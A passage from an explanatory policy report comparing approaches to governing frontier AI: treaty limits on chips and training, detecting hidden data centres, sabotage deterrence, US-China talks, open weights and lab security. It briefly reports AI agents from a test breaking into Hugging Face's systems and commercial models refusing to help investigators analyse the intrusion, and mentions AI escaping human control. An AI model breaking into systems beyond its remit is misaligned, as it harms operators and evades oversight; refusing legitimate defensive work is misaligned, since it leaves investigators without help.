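Scher and colleagues call the numbers their best guesses. The ban on training is strict, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computation as the ban allows. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

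The limits on chips and training complement each other. Under optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore break the rules, but only slowly.

Countries would have 120 days to bring every larger cluster into a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. To train a model between the two limits, a developer would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and could use only techniques on an approved list.

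Inspectors would also have to check that chips said to be running old models weren't training new ones. Slow cables between the chips would make large training runs impractical. Inspectors could also measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility and normally refuse sales to countries outside the agreement.

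### Research, inspections and breaches

Limits on computation would become less effective if researchers kept finding ways to train equally good models with fewer chips. The draft therefore restricts research into much more efficient training of general-purpose AI, into training spread across sites outside the monitored facilities, and into better AI chips. It allows work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

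To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 researchers, and think that probably hundreds of them are critical. Governments could plausibly keep track of that many people. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people could develop a completely different kind of AI on ordinary computers without attracting attention.

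These powers could help an authoritarian government control its scientists. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only readers who already think companies are likely to build one.

A country that suspected a hidden project could request a "challenge inspection" of any site it chose. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, though under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Their draft partly compensates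 for the veto by having both powers run their own intelligence efforts. A veto would look suspicious, but a government could always say it was protecting military secrets.

Penalties for a breach would start with closer monitoring and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage, seize or bomb the chips if they stated publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop. The other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. A country could leave the agreement with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and could still be attacked if it went on to pursue superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so Scher and colleagues have reason to back their agreement with a threat of force as well. That threat would be credible against a small country but extremely dangerous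 to carry out against China or the United States.

### Finding a hidden data centre

These penalties can work only if someone detects the breach. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are, and that locating them all could take days or weeks. For smaller clusters, their notes on the chip limit describe how hard detection would be but don't give a probability. The table adds approximate power use, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip including cooling, and training times based on MIRI's assumption that chips process 8-bit numbers at half their maximum speed.

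| H100s | How hard to find, according to MIRI | Power | Time to reach MIRI's ban (10²⁴) | Time to repeat GPT-4's training (2 × 10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 140 MW | 3 hours | 2 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 14 MW | 28 hours | 23 days |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 1.4 MW | 12 days | 8 months |
| 100 | Becoming quite difficult | 140 kW | 4 months | 6 years |
| 16 | Challenging | 22 kW | 2 years | 40 years |

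A government could easily hide a cluster of 1,000 chips in an industrial area, because it uses about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. Such a cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in eight months, but leading developers now use far more computation than GPT-4 needed. A training run 25 times as large would take 16 years on 1,000 chips and about 19 months on 10,000. Unless its researchers found much better methods, a covert project trying to match the leaders would need a cluster so large that MIRI expects agencies would find it.

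Investigators could start with chip accounting, which compares production with the chips that owners have declared or destroyed:

missing chips = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed

Small errors in chip records matter a great deal. If American computing power equals 30 million H100s, as ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria estimates, records that are 99.9 per cent accurate would still leave the equivalent of 30,000 H100s unaccounted for. Counting should work better for new chips than for those that have already passed through several resellers, because only a few factories make new chips.

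Data centres also leave physical traces. A large cluster needs a strong power connection, and it needs a lot of cooling because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Satellites can photograph new substations and cooling units, and infrared cameras can pick up the heat. A government could put the chips underground or beside a steelworks to hide these signs, but it would still have to buy transformers, generators and network equipment. Procurement records might reveal an unknown company buying all three for a building with no obvious purpose.

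Staff movements can be just as revealing. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Today an analyst might notice that twenty AI researchers have stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town.

The best evidence may come from a whistleblower, and MIRI's draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people know enough to expose a project and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is 87 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if only 20 people know enough.

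A large workforce doesn't guarantee an early leak, because fear can keep everyone quiet at once. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a secret weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments began to understand its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. That convention had no inspections, so MIRI's agreement should do better.

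### Combining weak signals

Most of these clues also have innocent explanations. Investigators can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each one should change their minds:

odds after a clue = odds before × (chance of the clue at a covert site ÷ chance of the clue at an ordinary site)

Suppose they have a shortlist of 100 buildings and know that exactly one contains a covert data centre. The numbers in this table are invented to show the method.

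| Clue | Chance at a covert site | Chance at an ordinary site | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually high power use | 80% | 20% | 4 |
| Cooling equipment bought through a shell company | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| AI engineers moving nearby | 30% | 3% | 10 |

Each building starts with odds of 1 to 99. If a building shows all three clues, its odds become 400 to 99, a probability of about 80 per cent. The strongest clue alone would raise the probability to only 9 per cent.

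Investigators can multiply the ratios like this only if the clues are independent, meaning that among sites of the same kind, one clue doesn't make another more likely. A warm roof adds almost no evidence beyond high power use, because the electricity produces the heat. An analyst who counted the roof as another fourfold clue would raise the estimate from 80 to 94 per cent with almost no new evidence. A secretive but legal bitcoin mine could also both use a lot of power and buy its cooling equipment through a shell company.

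The number of candidate buildings also matters. If a country had 10,000, about three innocent ones would show all three clues, and inspectors could easily visit them. But the covert site has only a 12 per cent chance of showing all three. If investigators followed up every building with at least two clues, they would have a 55 per cent chance of including the covert site, but they would also have to visit about 170 innocent buildings. At MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year, that would take more than eight years. Chip accounting and informants are therefore especially valuable if they can reduce the number of candidates.

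### Deterrence by sabotage

A threat requires no signed agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a deterrent called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that if one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, fearing both its success and a loss of control over the AI. If every state knew this, none would have much reason to try.

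*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and the corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. It cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. It says that for stability, each side must see what the other is doing and be able to sabotage it.

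Rivals might need to see a great deal. Suppose a leader values success at 100 points and a failed attempt at minus 20, again purely for illustration. The attempt is worth making if

100 × (1 − p) > 20 × p

where p is the chance that rivals stop it. The leader will go ahead unless p is above 83 per cent. The more a government thinks it would gain from superintelligence, the more certain its rivals' sabotage has to be.

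Satellites can show a rival's data centre but not how good the models inside are. A company that kept its best model for its own researchers might make rapid progress without changing the building or its power use. Rivals would then have to choose between attacking a project that might be harmless and waiting until it was too late. Inspections like those in MIRI's draft would help, but deterrence would then depend on an agreement.

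Training runs often fail because of faulty chips or software, so the victim of covert sabotage may fix the fault and start again, undeterred. If the saboteur makes its responsibility obvious, the victim may retaliate. A developer may also mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage and blame a country that had nothing to do with it.

Iran's nuclear programme shows how sabotage can escalate. Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010 but didn't end the programme. In June 2025, both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Neither had to fear nuclear retaliation, but a country that sabotaged American or Chinese AI projects would. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb, but decided against it. China tested its first bomb in 1964.

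*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticises MAIM for risking this kind of military escalation. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that they are describing an incentive that states may soon have, not recommending attacks. They also argue that managing MAIM carefully could prevent escalation, just as the prospect of nuclear war may have discouraged states from starting one. The second reply is less convincing, because nuclear deterrence succeeds when neither side attacks, whereas MAIM may require a state to attack first, on uncertain evidence, while its rival is still only developing AI.

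MAIM has the advantage that China and the United States could deter each other without a treaty, an inspectorate or the consent of any other country. However, they would still need some shared understanding of which projects would provoke an attack. Otherwise, one of them might provoke an attack unknowingly.

### Punishing attacks on American AI

Gekker and colleagues propose a narrower kind of deterrence, in which the United States would threaten consequences for foreign states that steal its AI models, sabotage its AI infrastructure or coerce its AI staff. This would add a threat of punishment to the company defences described in the first two views, but it wouldn't stop a rival from secretly training a model with its own chips and methods.

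The strategy would have two parts. A detailed, mostly classified document would guide officials on how to respond to different attacks, for example with sanctions or diplomatic measures. A short public statement would warn other states without committing the government to an exact response. They argue that a foreign state could now reasonably conclude that stealing from a private AI company carries little risk, because Washington has never said how it would respond.

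Gekker and colleagues think that the US government can usually identify who is behind a major cyberattack but finds it harder to prove this in public. In the distillation dispute, for example, the American agencies' accusation included some impossible dates. A government that intends to punish theft would need to be more careful with its evidence. Gekker and colleagues want the strategy to settle in advance how officials should act when the accused state denies responsibility. They also want responses severe enough to hurt without starting a spiral of retaliation.

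Only the US government has to adopt this strategy, but because companies own most of the assets, it would have to agree with them on what each side must do. Foreign spies could also learn where to look from an announcement of which assets matter most. Gekker and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend choosing the public wording carefully.

Their strategy could also undermine MAIM. If the United States punishes every act of sabotage against its AI companies, it discourages the attacks that are supposed to restrain an American bid for dominance. Strong company security also hinders these attacks, because isolated networks and guarded buildings keep out saboteurs as well as thieves. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. If the United States fully protects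 its projects, China can't be confident of stopping them if necessary, so the United States would have to reassure China in another way, such as by offering inspections.

### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about limits on it. In September 2026, they announced a dialogue on its risks and benefits, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Such a channel could reduce the danger of misattribution if each side used it to ask about a suspicious failure before retaliating. MIRI's list of preparations for an agreement includes hotlines of this kind.

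On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, four days after Washington announced its new restrictions on rented computing power. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. It isn't clear whether officials held the dialogue's promised November session. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent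 says* (2026).

An agreement like MIRI's would need far more than this, and Xi and Trump disagree about whether to seek one. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Xi, speaking in Shenzhen, called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said that the United States opposed any global AI regulation and would not allow it.

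## Fifth view: exclusion fails or costs too much, so prepare for wide access

People who hold the fifth view expect powerful AI to reach people its developers never authorised, whether or not Trump and Xi agree on a treaty. They would rather spend money making hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack than keeping models, ideas and chips away from everyone who might misuse them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier inventions such as electricity rather than treating it as an approaching superintelligence. They reject non-proliferation policies such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on open weights, which limit how many people and organisations can obtain powerful AI. They favour resilience instead, meaning a society's capacity to deal with harm and keep working.

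They call non-proliferation brittle because it relies on one barrier. If someone leaks the weights, or finds a much cheaper way to train a model, there may be no other defence. Resilience puts defences in many places. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) points out that a group that wants to use a model for a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A government can make several of these harder to acquire.

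In a hypothetical case, if three obstacles each stop 60 per cent of attempts, independently of one another, they stop about 94 per cent together. If one fails completely, the other two still stop 84 per cent. A single obstacle that stops 95 per cent does slightly better while it works, but if it fails completely, no attempts are stopped.

The same numbers are also a reason to have both, since only about 0.3 per cent of attempts would get past the barrier and all three obstacles. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) accordingly proposes adaptation as a complement to limits on who has AI. Holders of the fifth view need further arguments to show that exclusion isn't worth much effort, and they offer four.

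### Capable models spread anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many organisations already publish their code, data and training methods, and that a state can easily afford to train a leading model. In 2026, they put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) why keeping a particular ability scarce gets harder every year. Reaching the frontier becomes more expensive, but reaching any fixed level of ability becomes cheaper. If better methods continue to halve the necessary compute every eight months, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $1.6 million in four years, even if chips didn't improve. Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford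 estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

Toner imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Rules meant to keep a given AI ability away from terrorists would likewise become more invasive and less effective over time.

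This is a good argument against trying to deny everyone a dangerous ability forever. It is much weaker against keeping a rival state behind the leaders, because an ability that has become cheap is no longer at the frontier. Toner says her argument doesn't cover that case. Open models exist only because companies choose to publish them. A law could stop American companies from doing so, but Moonshot and other Chinese developers could continue.

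Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks restrictions could even increase the danger. He argues that people who lose access to open models will turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and unofficial tools, where nobody can supervise them. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools. He also mentions a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips.

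Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that the restrictions increased danger overall. An employee who pastes a report into a forbidden chatbot isn't building a weapon, and some would-be attackers may give up if the easiest tool disappears. Gomes is more convincing about ordinary users. He expects more of them to stay where someone can audit them if governments offer subsidised, monitored services.

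### Secrecy shuts out defenders and researchers

On 24 July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies published an open letter defending open weights. Early counts of signatories ranged from 25 (Lichtenberg, 2026) to 77 (PPC Land). By 3 August there were more than 270, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which contains the full text.

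The signatories argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect and simulate attacks. They also expect a large community of outside researchers to find faults that a company's own staff miss. They admit that nobody can control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

They got a good example that month, when AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face tried to use commercial AI models to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's recorded actions, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the analysis took hours instead of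 days and that no stolen passwords or attack data had to leave the company.

Hugging Face itself says the case is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Closed providers could fix part of the problem by approving investigators in advance. But a small hospital may not think to apply before an attack, and even if approved, it may be unwilling to send the evidence to a provider.

Secrecy also limits safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that some of this research needs. A company could give outsiders access, but it would choose which ones. Open models only partly solve this, because studying one may show how such systems generally work without revealing the faults of a particular closed model.

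Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter in a post on 27 July. He says the company has never advocated a ban on open weights, but he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He is most worried about biology, where an attacker might act quickly while vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute.

The signatories have better evidence for software. Kapoor and Narayanan describe fuzzers, programs that look for faults by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years, fuzzers have found faults on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, yet they became a standard tool for defenders, who can repair a fault if they find it first. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences improved, and that teenagers could bring down major websites.

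### Exclusion concentrates power

If only a few companies may offer powerful AI, their customers have to accept their prices, rules and mistakes. One fault could also affect everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when so many computers ran Microsoft Windows that a single worm could spread through a large share of them.

Enforcing exclusion would give governments more power too. Kapoor and Narayanan expect that a government serious about non-proliferation would eventually have to license model releases, restrict open weights and perhaps limit researchers' movements. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

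This objection applies to some measures much more than others. A law against publishing models restricts what people can say and build, whereas a company can secure its own weights without any new government powers. The company still decides who benefits, and critics suspect that this is part of the appeal. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. Amodei denies this.

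Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every new model that creates demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI earn money by selling access to models that nobody else has. Commercial interest doesn't explain everything, since OpenAI and Google also signed the letter.

Open weights also spread the ability to use AI more than the ability to build it. Only 30 countries have public cloud data centres with AI chips, according to research that Gomes cites, and the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance. A ministry in a country without such chips can download and adapt a small model, which makes the ministry less dependent on foreign services, but it still depends on a foreign company choosing to publish the next model.

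How much weight to give the concentration of power depends partly on whether superintelligence is likely. Scher and colleagues fear concentrated power too, but they would accept tight control because they think the alternative could kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that promoting open models might make a superintelligence harder to control if one is possible, and they recommend doing it cautiously and being ready to change course. But a government that changes course can't recall weights that developers have already released.

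### No standard can promise to stop a state

RAND makes only a cautious claim for SL5, its highest security level, and sceptics think even that is too optimistic. A company could follow every rule in the standard while spies used a method nobody had anticipated. The most protective rules, such as near-total isolation, are also the most inconvenient, so managers may adopt a weaker version and still claim to meet the standard.

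This shows that security can fail, but not that it's useless. Suppose a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing a model in any given year, and better security reduces that to 20 per cent. The chance that the model is still safe after two years rises from 25 to 64 per cent, and by then the model may be out of date. Resilience can't guarantee safety either, because nobody can promise that every hospital will install its software updates. The argument does count strongly against any plan in which a single theft would be disastrous.

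### What this view would fund instead

To improve computer security, Kapoor and Narayanan would pay experts to attack the systems of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses with AI's help, then report the weaknesses. They would also extend bug bounties, which reward people who report faults, beyond technology companies' products. A system with a known fault stays vulnerable until someone writes a repair and its operator installs it, so the money would have to pay for technicians as well as AI tools. Toner wants developers to build the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers can get them. ICLE, a policy institute that also favours defence over non-proliferation, expects defence to resemble fraud prevention, with constant monitoring of systems in use.

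For biology, both essays recommend screening orders for DNA, which laboratories often buy from companies that make it to order. Before shipping, the company compares the requested sequence with known dangerous ones, and may also check the customer. This works whether the customer got the idea from an AI model or a textbook. But nearly every supplier has to take part, because a refused customer can try another one. Toner's list also includes disease monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, and vaccines or drugs that work against many viruses.

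Some attacks will succeed anyway, so the money would also go towards limiting the damage. Toner suggests plans for restoring the economy after a major cyberattack. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose a model they can run on their own machines and test it before they need it.

Holders of this view disagree about safeguards that survive release. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a common label for versions without safeguards, so more durable safeguards would be valuable. *Beyond the Binary* recommends investing in them and letting developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Anthropic and AE Studio have studied training models in modules, which might make open models safer. But Narayanan and Kapoor count removing dangerous abilities from a model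 as non-proliferation, and think most non-proliferation measures weaken resilience in the long run.

They expect resilience to be far less burdensome than strict non-proliferation, though they don't estimate the cost of either. But resilience is harder to organise. A president can restrict a few AI companies with an order, while preparing thousands of hospitals and utilities takes legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies.

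### Using exclusion to buy time

The main reply to the fifth view is that all this preparation takes years and exclusion gives society more of them. Toner accepts a limited version of this. She calls the time available an adaptation buffer, which starts when people can see that a dangerous ability is coming and ends when it becomes widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

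Suppose researchers see in January 2027 that models will soon be able to do something dangerous, and an open model can do it by March 2028. Defenders have 14 months to prepare. If they need 24, researchers would have to warn them ten months earlier, or developers would have to delay the open model by ten months. Toner supports better forecasting and limited delays, but not trying to keep the ability scarce indefinitely.

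Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vetted release of Claude Mythos Preview, was an attempt to create such a buffer. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* dates its launch to 7 April 2026 and says it was meant to let defenders prepare before similar abilities spread. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and some people considered its hacking skills comparable to Mythos Preview's, according to O'Reilly (2026). One company's restraint had given defenders much less time than they might have hoped. Some of the buffer remained, because OpenAI could still monitor its customers and close accounts, which it couldn't have done with an open model.

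Holders of the fifth view answer that extra time helps only if governments use it to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor think non-proliferation distracts from defences closer to where attacks happen. Recent American policy gives them some support. Congressional leaders agreed to put three measures on chips and chipmaking into the defence bill. On resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan found little federal action in May 2026 beyond a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination on cyber-risks. Programmes like Glasswing start with large technology companies, and the schools and small hospitals that most need time may never hear of them.

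This is a good reason to start preparing now, but not to refuse a delay. If defending against a new virus takes years, as Amodei argues, a buffer of a few months is far too short, and even an imperfect extension would help. Toner admits that adaptation may fail if AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive together. She is also much less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience of adapting to those.

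### Controls on chips but not on models

Some people who oppose restrictions on models still support restrictions on hardware. Toner thinks export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but could reduce the number of organisations able to build the largest clusters. Kapoor and Narayanan call chip export controls a modest intervention, but doubt the controls can keep dangerous abilities from becoming widely accessible.

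Gomes goes further and wants chips to enforce some rules, using secure modules like those described in the third view. Chips would keep a signed record of large training runs and regularly check in with an authority. Those that missed a check-in would lose some functions. He argues that this would make AI development visible without limiting what anyone may train. He also wants each copy of the most capable models to run only on approved machines, which would stop unauthorised copying. This rule is hard to reconcile with his defence of open weights, since everyone who downloads a model makes another copy of it.

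## Can developers keep out a state's intelligence service?

People who would prioritise protecting model weights believe that a company could stop most attacks by a capable state if it spent enough and started early enough, while those who would rather prepare for wide access think a determined state will get in anyway. Both sides can accept that the most capable states could probably get in today, because Anthropic has said that no leading developer, itself included, has adequate defences against them. If a developer's defences did become adequate, outsiders would find it hard to tell.

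### Checklists and audits

The cheapest way to evaluate a company's security is to compare it with a list. An assessor could take RAND's 262 controls for SL3 and ask for evidence of each one, such as a document, a setting or a log. A perfect score would show that the company has every control RAND thought necessary, but not that the controls work well together or that the list is complete. When RAND (2024) published its scale, it warned against treating the levels as part of a compliance regime. Spies can read the list too, and a company that has to pass will spend its money on whatever is on it.

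Companies may overrate their own security, so an outside auditor is better. The auditor interviews staff, reads logs and tests a sample of the machines. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 servers would run an unapproved program. An attacker needs only one of them, but an auditor who tests 50 servers at random has a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten.

An audit also describes the company on a single date. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) argue in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft, that such snapshots suit AI data centres badly because the models and data change so often. They want automatic, real-time logging wherever anyone accesses the data.

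The auditor may also be working from the wrong standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews widely used standards, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2, and concludes that they were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't adequately cover checkpoints, the copies of a partly trained model that a developer regularly saves so that training can resume after a breakdown. These files are portable, but a company could be certified without anyone asking how many it has or who can copy them.

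### Simulated attacks

A red team is a group of specialists whom a company hires to break into its own systems. If they get the weights out, they have proved that at least one route is open, which a checklist can't do. If they fail, the result is evidence only about attackers with similar skills and resources. RAND's experts thought an amateur might have less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, compared with more than 80 per cent for the most capable states. Two consultants who give up after three weeks have tested the company against roughly class OC2. A test for SL4 would need about 100 specialists, a year and $10 million.

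Nobody has settled what such a test should involve. A specification would have to set the team's size, budget and starting access, and define success. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked specifications for top-level red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness among their priorities, and protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Irregular, which sells red-teaming and audits to AI developers, would profit from the recommendation. Three of the co-authors work there, and its researchers helped to design the interviews and workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The recommendation makes sense despite the conflict of interest.

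Banks already do something similar. Since 2014, the Bank of England has run a scheme in which hired teams imitate particular attackers, using intelligence about how those attackers work. EU law now requires the most important financial firms to undergo comparable tests at least every three years. The testers look for weaknesses and don't award a pass, so AI companies could copy the procedure but would still need a way to turn the results into a security level.

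Unlike a spy agency, a team hired to test a company's security can't threaten an engineer's parents, wait five years for an agent to get promoted, or bribe someone at a chip factory. One way to partly make up for this is to give the testers an engineer's account and see how far they get, which shows what a blackmailed engineer could do.

Even expensive testing can't establish that the chance of a theft is very small. To be 95 per cent confident that a class OC4 operation has less than a 5 per cent chance of success, a company would need 59 independent test attacks to fail in a row, at a cost of up to $590 million, and its systems would have to stay the same throughout. Even a 5 per cent chance may be too high, because a top cyber power can afford many such operations a year. If it aimed ten at the same company, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of success, it would have a 40 per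 cent chance of succeeding at least once. A single realistic test of SL5 could cost $1 billion.

### Proofs

A formal proof can cover every possible input to a program, whereas a test tries only some attacks. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked this kind of verification, which might rule out unauthorised exfiltration among other things, ninth in importance. An engineer could prove that the program controlling the exit from a weight enclave never lets out more than 4 gigabytes a day. If the proof is correct, nobody needs to test that limit with millions of messages.

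But the proof doesn't show that the building has no other exit, or that the chip runs the program properly. In 2009, researchers completed a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, but they had to assume that the hardware worked correctly. In 2018, researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that extract secrets from ordinary processors by measuring differences in timing. Spectre didn't invalidate the seL4 proof, which had never covered timing.

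### Why a quiet year proves little

The remaining evidence comes from real attacks. A confirmed theft would prove that a company's defences had failed, but a year without one is much harder to interpret, because the company may simply not have noticed. If it never raises a false alarm, the chance that a theft took place during a quiet year is

chance of an unnoticed theft = p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

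where p is the chance of a theft before anyone knows how the year went, and d is the chance that the company would have noticed it. The table uses an invented starting chance of 50 per cent.

| Chance of noticing a theft | Chance that one happened, after a year with no alarm |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 5% | 49% |

A year with no detected thefts is very reassuring if the company would notice nine thefts in ten, but it hardly changes the estimated risk of theft if the company would notice only one in five.

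Nobody knows the real figure for AI companies, but there are reasons to think it's low. Google took a year and a half to notice Linwei Ding's uploads, and he wasn't a professional spy. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The State Department, not Microsoft, noticed the intrusion. A US government review board found the next year that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

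Anthropic has also had two detection failures, neither involving stolen weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's filters against biological weapons were off for the contractors who rate its models' answers. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security practitioner's reading of the company's disclosures. In April 2026, contractors exploited a flaw in a vendor's platform and could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but an intelligence service would try to keep the company from ever finding out.

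Data centres also make detection difficult. Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in a large AI cluster fails every day and sometimes every hour, so odd behaviour is common. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the amount of data moving between the chips.

### What is known about the leading companies

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to the Reuters version in Daily Sabah, the report cited security assessments and two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters couldn't verify it. A fuller account, Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has looked into how these companies handle security. She told the newspaper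 that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

Neither account states who carried out the assessments or whether they involved a simulated attack. A company could claim to be at SL3 because it satisfied a checklist or because it beat a class OC3 red team, and the second claim would be much stronger.

The best earlier comparison is Thiergart's talk from May 2025. She estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun work on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She said this was her own estimate and that nobody had published the real position. If she and the Financial Times' sources were both right, the two companies moved up by one level at most in 18 months. They might have improved more than this suggests, since RAND published its detailed controls for SL3 only in August 2026 and assessors may now be stricter about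 what counts. Two informal estimates by different people can't establish a rate of progress, but they make it very unlikely that either company has quietly reached SL5.

Rosen thinks stopping a state would require the companies to isolate their systems, control their supply chains more tightly and restrict staff access, all of which could slow their research. She also thinks they would need classified information and expertise from the government. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, puts more of the responsibility on the companies, which she says "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

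### What the companies say about themselves

The best evidence on this question comes from Anthropic. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes its protections as a defence against criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. They don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that use chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, a level on its own scale that is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. A company has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses to customers and investors, so this admission is more convincing than a claim of strong security would be. Anthropic's claim that every other developer falls short too is less reliable, because it can't inspect its competitors' systems.

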